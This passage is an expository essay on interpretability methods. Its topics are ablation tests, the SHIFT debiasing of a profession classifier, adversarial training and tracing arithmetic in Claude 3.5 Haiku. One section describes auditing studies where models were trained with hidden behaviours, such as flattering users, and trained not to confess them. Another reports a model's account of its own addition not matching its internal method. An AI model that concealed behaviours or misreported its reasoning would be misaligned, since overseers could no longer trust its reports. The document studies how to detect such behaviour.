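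She then sets the component to zero, to its average value or to the value it takes on a different input, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect of the last kind of change as

effect = m(x, with a set to its value on x′) − m(x)

where a is the component's activity, x and x′ are two inputs, and m is some measure of the output. For example, x could be "The teacher", x′ "The teachers", and m the log probability of "are" as the next word minus that of "is". If the model uses the component to make the verb agree with the noun, giving it the value from "The teachers" should raise m.

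Damage to almost any part of a model can change its output, so the observer repeats the test on randomly chosen components of the same kind that are about as active as the proposed one. Suppose she alters 19 of these and the proposed component has a larger effect than any of them. If it were no different from the others, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of this happening.

### The profession classifier

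Marks and colleagues tried to find and remove a cue from a classifier that labels short biographies as professor or nurse. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A person sorting the same biographies would probably look for mentions of degrees and hospitals, and assume that an accurate classifier did too.

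The classifier took its features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. To find out what they were, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction representing one feature, each f is the strength of that feature, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. These directions are usually easier to interpret than single units, which often respond to several unrelated things because of superposition.

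The researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the probability that the classifier gave to the training label. Running the model again for every feature would have taken too long, so they used the slope of the output with respect to each feature. They found 67 features with a sizeable estimated effect.

They then judged the 67 features by hand, reading the passages from a large collection of text that activated each one most strongly and checking which words became more or less likely when they removed it. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. In a further step, they retrained the classifier's last layer on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

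The first two columns of figures in the table come from Marks and colleagues. The last two can be calculated from them because half of the test biographies fit the training pattern and half contradict it.

| Classifier | Right about profession | Matches gender | Right where gender fits the pattern | Right where gender contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
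| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| 55 features removed, last layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 55 single units removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Trained on all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Removing the features lowered accuracy by about 7 points where gender had pointed to the right answer and raised it by 60 where gender had pointed to the wrong one. Marks and colleagues do not list a comparison with removing 55 features at random, but random damage would be unlikely to help so much on one half of the test while hurting the other. The researchers' judgements about which features to remove were also good, since choosing 55 features with the test set's gender labels gave the same accuracy, 88.5%. They gave up judging single units by hand because the units were so hard to interpret, so the figures for units come from a version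 that chose them with the test labels.

However, a simpler method would have worked. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that removing ten features from the layer where the model first looks up each word gives 85.6%. Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the Bias in Bios biographies before training gives 93.7% and requires no autoencoder. Someone has to suspect gender before deleting those words, but counting how often each word goes with each label, as Poliak and colleagues did, would have put "she" at the top of the list. The profession case is therefore good evidence that removing internal features can change which cue a classifier relies on, but not that the SHIFT procedure finds cues that simpler checks miss.

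### Finding planted behaviours

In a stricter test, researchers plant something in a model and ask an investigator who doesn't know what it is to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, then trained it further not to admit to the behaviour. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

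The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a third model write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target. Tools that used the internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference on targets that had learned from example conversations, and they often lowered success on targets given the stronger training.

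Some of these failures came from the investigator rather than the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes neglected a tool, could not tell useful output from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a guess.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models, each with one of three quirks. One quirk was to mention submarines when cued by a military subject. They adjusted seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of four internal tools still varied greatly with the training method. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original training data than when they added it afterwards. It was usually much harder to find when a model learned it from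 another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

A natural shortcut also comes from ordinary training data, so it may be closer to the quirks that were hard to find. But Szablewski and colleagues ran the tools on general text rather than on text chosen to trigger the quirk, which is like looking for a hospital's tag in X-rays that have none. An observer explaining a particular decision has the input that contains the cue, so her task may be easier. Until someone measures this, failing to find a shortcut in a model's internals is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

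### Correct sums by another method

The risk discussed so far is that an observer imagines the wrong cue. She can also identify the right cue but be wrong about how the model uses it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers approximated the model's computation with 30 million easier-to-read features and tracked which features influenced which others. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, looking up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

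When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The tracing showed the same features active as before, and no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. The model's method overlaps with the human one, because many people have also memorised the sums of single digits.

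The last-digit feature turned up in unexpected places, such as when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. The model was apparently adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, rather than remembering the article, as a person would assume. To test this, the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9". Since 9 plus 9 is 18, the new year should end in 8, and the model did predict 1998.

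Other models also use methods that aren't taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and concluded that they represent numbers as points on a helix and add using an algorithm the researchers call "Clock". For example, on a dial with ten marks, turning the hand 6 marks from 0 and then 9 more leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small network that learned a related method for addition with remainders, which researchers understood only after examining the network's internals.

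The model's method of adding matters when it makes a mistake. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model chooses the number with the right last digit that is closest to its rough estimate. If it estimated 36 + 59 as 88, it would answer 85, and an observer would conclude that it had forgotten to carry the 1. But if it estimated 41 + 52 as 87, it would answer 83, although there is nothing to carry. Errors of exactly ten on sums without a carry would count against the idea that the model adds the way schools teach, and the observer could look for them without access to the model's internals.

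Lindsey and colleagues say that this kind of tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They named the features before running the interventions, so they could not adjust the names to suit the results.

### Naming a component

Mechanistic tests partly avoid the problem of explaining a model's decision by imagining a human's. If setting a component to zero changes the output, and setting comparable components to zero doesn't, then the component matters, even if nobody can name what it responds to. But the observer usually wants to name it, so she reads the passages that activate the component and looks for what they have in common. This again relies on what a person would notice.

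People make characteristic mistakes when they describe features. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe features and rate how interpretable they were. Many of the descriptions named a topic, such as "text about politics", and missed a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. Features from the profession classifier got an average rating of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for single units. However, Hase and Bansal also collected ratings from their participants and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

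An intervention can seem to confirm the wrong name for a feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes features that look like features for reasoning because they separate reasoning passages from other text. Some may respond only to words that are common in those passages, such as "wait". Strengthening one of these makes the model write "wait" more often, which may come with more backtracking. The output then looks more reflective, as someone who thought the feature represented reasoning would have predicted.

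The observer can address this difficulty by treating the feature's name as a prediction and scoring it, as with any other reconstruction. Sharkey and colleagues make this check the last of three steps, after dividing the network into parts and describing what each part does. If the feature stands for reasoning, it should stay active when someone rewrites a passage of reasoning without the word "wait", and it should stay inactive for "Wait for the bus". If it stands for the word, it should do the opposite in both cases. Passages of reasoning that contain "wait" fit both names, so collecting more of them doesn't help the observer decide which is right. She will mostly find such passages if she looks only at the examples that activate the feature most strongly.

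This is a good reply, since it doesn't matter how the observer came up with the name. But she can test only names that somebody thinks of, and a name that passes may still be too broad or too narrow for texts she hasn't tried. Some components may have no name that passes.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* tries to detect such cases without a name.

In that 2025 paper, a language model acts as judge. It sees five passages, one of which does not activate the feature, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A high score shows that the other four passages share a recognisable pattern, but not that the feature responds to it. A low score could mean that there is no pattern or that the judge cannot recognise it. The second possibility matters most for a reconstruction.

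### What the list of features leaves out

The cue may also be missing from the list. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the unexplained remainder ε made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in a layer's activity. Even a small remainder can contain an important cue, because variance is a poor guide to importance. In the two-cue example, the hidden measurement varied a hundredth as much as the visible one, so it had a ten-thousandth of the variance, yet it determined the network's output whenever the two conflicted. If a layer carried the cues at those sizes, an autoencoder could leave out the hidden one and still reproduce the activity almost perfectly. An account built from the named features would then make sense to people but would not accurately describe how the model decides.

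The observer can at least measure how much she is missing. Marks and colleagues treat the error term ε as a separate component and estimate its effect on the output along with the others. If removing ε changes many decisions, the named features do not fully explain them. She still can't name the missing cue, but she can judge how far to trust the features she has named.

### Training a network to ignore fragile patterns

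Engineers who can replace a network have another remedy. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures. *Adversarial training* minimises the average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [max over δ in Δ of L(w, x + δ, y)]

Here w denotes the network's weights, x a picture with label y, δ a perturbation from the allowed set Δ, and L the loss. In practice, training alternates between searching for a damaging perturbation of each picture and adjusting the weights so that the network still gives the correct label.

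The two-cue example shows why this favours cues that people can see. The attack barely affects the visible cue but makes the hidden one point to the wrong class, so training raises the visible cue's weight and reduces the hidden cue's weight to zero. A negative weight would not help, because the attacker would push the hidden cue the other way. The new network relies on the visible cue, as a person would, and is right 90% of the time instead of 95%.

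Adversarial training also made real networks less accurate on unaltered pictures, by about 4 points in Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and by up to 12 in Mouton and colleagues' medical experiments.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that the resulting features make more sense to people. First, the saliency map from Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained network looked more sensible than the one from their ordinary network. A map seems sensible when it matches the one a person would have drawn, so this may show only that the map looks right. Second, the relabelling experiments do not depend on anyone's impression. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, a new network learned little from them. The adversarially trained network evidently had fewer useful patterns that a small change could reverse.

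Adversarial training protects only against the changes in Δ. If the attacker's limit in the two-cue example were small enough, the hidden cue would count as robust and the network would still learn to use it. When Crawford and colleagues doubled the attacker's limit from eight steps to sixteen, the accuracy of their adversarially trained network fell sharply. Small perturbations also can't turn snow into grass, so an adversarially trained network could still call a husky on snow a wolf.

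Adversarial training also produces a different network, and an explanation of the new one does not explain what the old one did. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained networks gave different labels to at least 14.3% of unmodified photographs. Matching answers don't show that two networks used the same cue. In the two-cue example, the old network was following the hidden cue even when the new one gave the same answer. Retraining a hospital's X-ray classifier may prevent the next mistake, but it will not explain why the original classifier missed a fracture last month.

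Removing features from the profession classifier also produced a new classifier. But until the researchers retrained its last layer, it differed from the original only in the 55 features they had set to zero, so those features caused any change in its answers. Adversarial training can change every weight, so comparing the networks before and after it cannot identify the cue that the old one used.
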